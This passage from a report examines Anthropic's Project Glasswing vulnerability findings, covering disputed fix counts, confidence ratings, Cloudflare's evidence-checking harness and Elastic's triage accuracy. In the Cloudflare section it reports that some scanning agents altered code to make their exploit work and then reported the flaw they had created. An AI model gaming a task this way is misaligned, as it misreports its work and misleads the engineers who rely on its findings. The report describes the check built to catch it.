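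VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, has followed Glasswing since April. Its researcher Patrick Garrity argues that the project burdens maintainers with unimportant findings. He counts 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, far fewer than the 1,654 duplicates. He also links 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, to Anthropic, and finds evidence of exploitation by attackers for only two.

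Dividing fixes by candidates makes the project look worse than it is, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. They had patched 12% of the reported findings by November, up from 6% in May. The low number of exploited flaws could mean that the flaws were unimportant, or that maintainers fixed them before attackers found them.

Garrity also questions how the share of confirmed findings could rise while duplicates and withdrawn findings accumulated. The definition explains much of this, because it counts duplicates as true. But it also makes the percentage less useful to maintainers, because duplicates give them extra work with no benefit.

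In May, Anthropic said there were few patches because many reports were still within the 90 days it normally allows for a fix, some maintainers had patched flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. By November, all 1,596 reports from before 22 May were more than five months old, so the 90-day limit no longer explained their missing patches. Even if all 629 patches were for these reports, most of the reports would still have no known patch, unless many were duplicates.

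Both companies have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic sells the models and a code-scanning product, so it gains if its findings look accurate and important. VulnCheck sells a service that helps customers prioritize vulnerabilities, so it gains if most vulnerabilities look unimportant. Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment before the article appeared.

### Two pairs of numbers that don't match

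Anthropic's own records contain two different counts of fixes. Its dashboard lists 629 findings as patched, while its ledger marks 217 entries as fixed and another 4,866 as disclosed. Those ledger entries add up to 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's 5,087 reported findings. The two records therefore seem to cover the same findings, and about 412 patched ones are probably still marked as disclosed in the ledger.

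Anthropic's publication rules explain part of the delay. The company generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, according to *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026). But the dashboard listed 421 patches by 8 September, 55 days before the November update. Unless Anthropic extended the wait for many of them, the ledger should have shown more than 217 fixes by that update, so slow or incomplete updates probably contributed too. The figure of 629 is probably the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have fixed, although outsiders can't yet check most of those fixes.

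The counts of unreviewed reports differ for another reason. In October, Anthropic said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000, but the November dashboard lists 3,225. In between, Anthropic found that many of the reports duplicated its other findings, and it stopped counting those and some that it had withdrawn. The ledger lists 1,654 duplicates, about enough to explain the drop. Maintainers still had to deal with the duplicates, so the October figure better reflects their workload.

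### Confidence ratings in code-security tools

The dashboard covers severity but not confidence, although Anthropic's commercial tools rate both. According to Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), Claude Code Security has Claude try to disprove each of its findings before an analyst sees them, then gives each a confidence rating. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a similar rating of how likely a vulnerability is to be real.

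The first announcement doesn't report how often findings with each confidence rating turned out to be true. Readers can't work this out from the ledger either, because the details Anthropic publishes for each finding don't include a confidence rating. If Claude also rated its confidence in the Glasswing candidates, Anthropic could compare those ratings with the firms' 6,376 verdicts and publish a reliability table, though it would mostly cover serious findings. Until users see such results, they should test the ratings on their own code before using them to decide which findings to skip.

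### Cloudflare's checks before human review

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and a Glasswing partner, found the models' own expressions of doubt unhelpful. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that findings hedged with words such as "possibly" and "potentially" far outnumbered the solid ones, and each hedged finding took human attention to dismiss. False findings were also more common in code written in languages such as C and C++, where programmers manage memory directly.

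Cloudflare therefore requires evidence before a finding reaches its engineers. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes the main steps:

1. The agent that searches for flaws must state who the attacker is and which security boundary the flaw lets them cross.
2. It must supply a proposed patch and a test that demonstrates the flaw on the original code. Cloudflare treats a finding without a working test as false.
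3. An ordinary program checks that the files named in the finding exist and that the test and patch are valid code.
4. A separate agent, which can't submit findings of its own, tries to disprove the claim.
5. A different model merges duplicates and uses information about Cloudflare's live systems to judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw.

The test has to run on the original code because some agents edited the code to make their exploit work, then reported the flaw they had created. A person must also review every patch before it becomes part of the software.

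By June, the search had produced 20,799 raw candidates, of which about 12,057 remained after the first four steps. Findings from another search system brought the total to 13,841. The last step removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were low-risk or assigned to the wrong code, which left 7,245 for the engineering teams.

Requiring a working test can catch errors that a second model would repeat, but such a test proves only that the bug exists. Anthropic also sent curl's maintainers code to reproduce its findings, but 36 of the 45 were ordinary bugs. Cloudflare can establish more than a bug's existence because it knows how its own software runs, information that an outside scanner usually lacks.

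Cloudflare doesn't say how many of the 7,245 findings its engineers later rejected. It also makes no claim about how many flaws the system misses, since nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a large codebase. Auditing a sample of the candidates rejected by the system's checks would at least show how many real flaws those checks wrongly discard.

Elastic, a software company, tested its automated triage of incoming vulnerability reports on 764 reports with known outcomes. The system agreed with human engineers 85% of the time and cost roughly \$2 per report. A person still makes every final decision. Elastic tuned the triage rules on its full collection of more than 3,300 reports, and if that collection includes the 764, the system may do worse on new reports.
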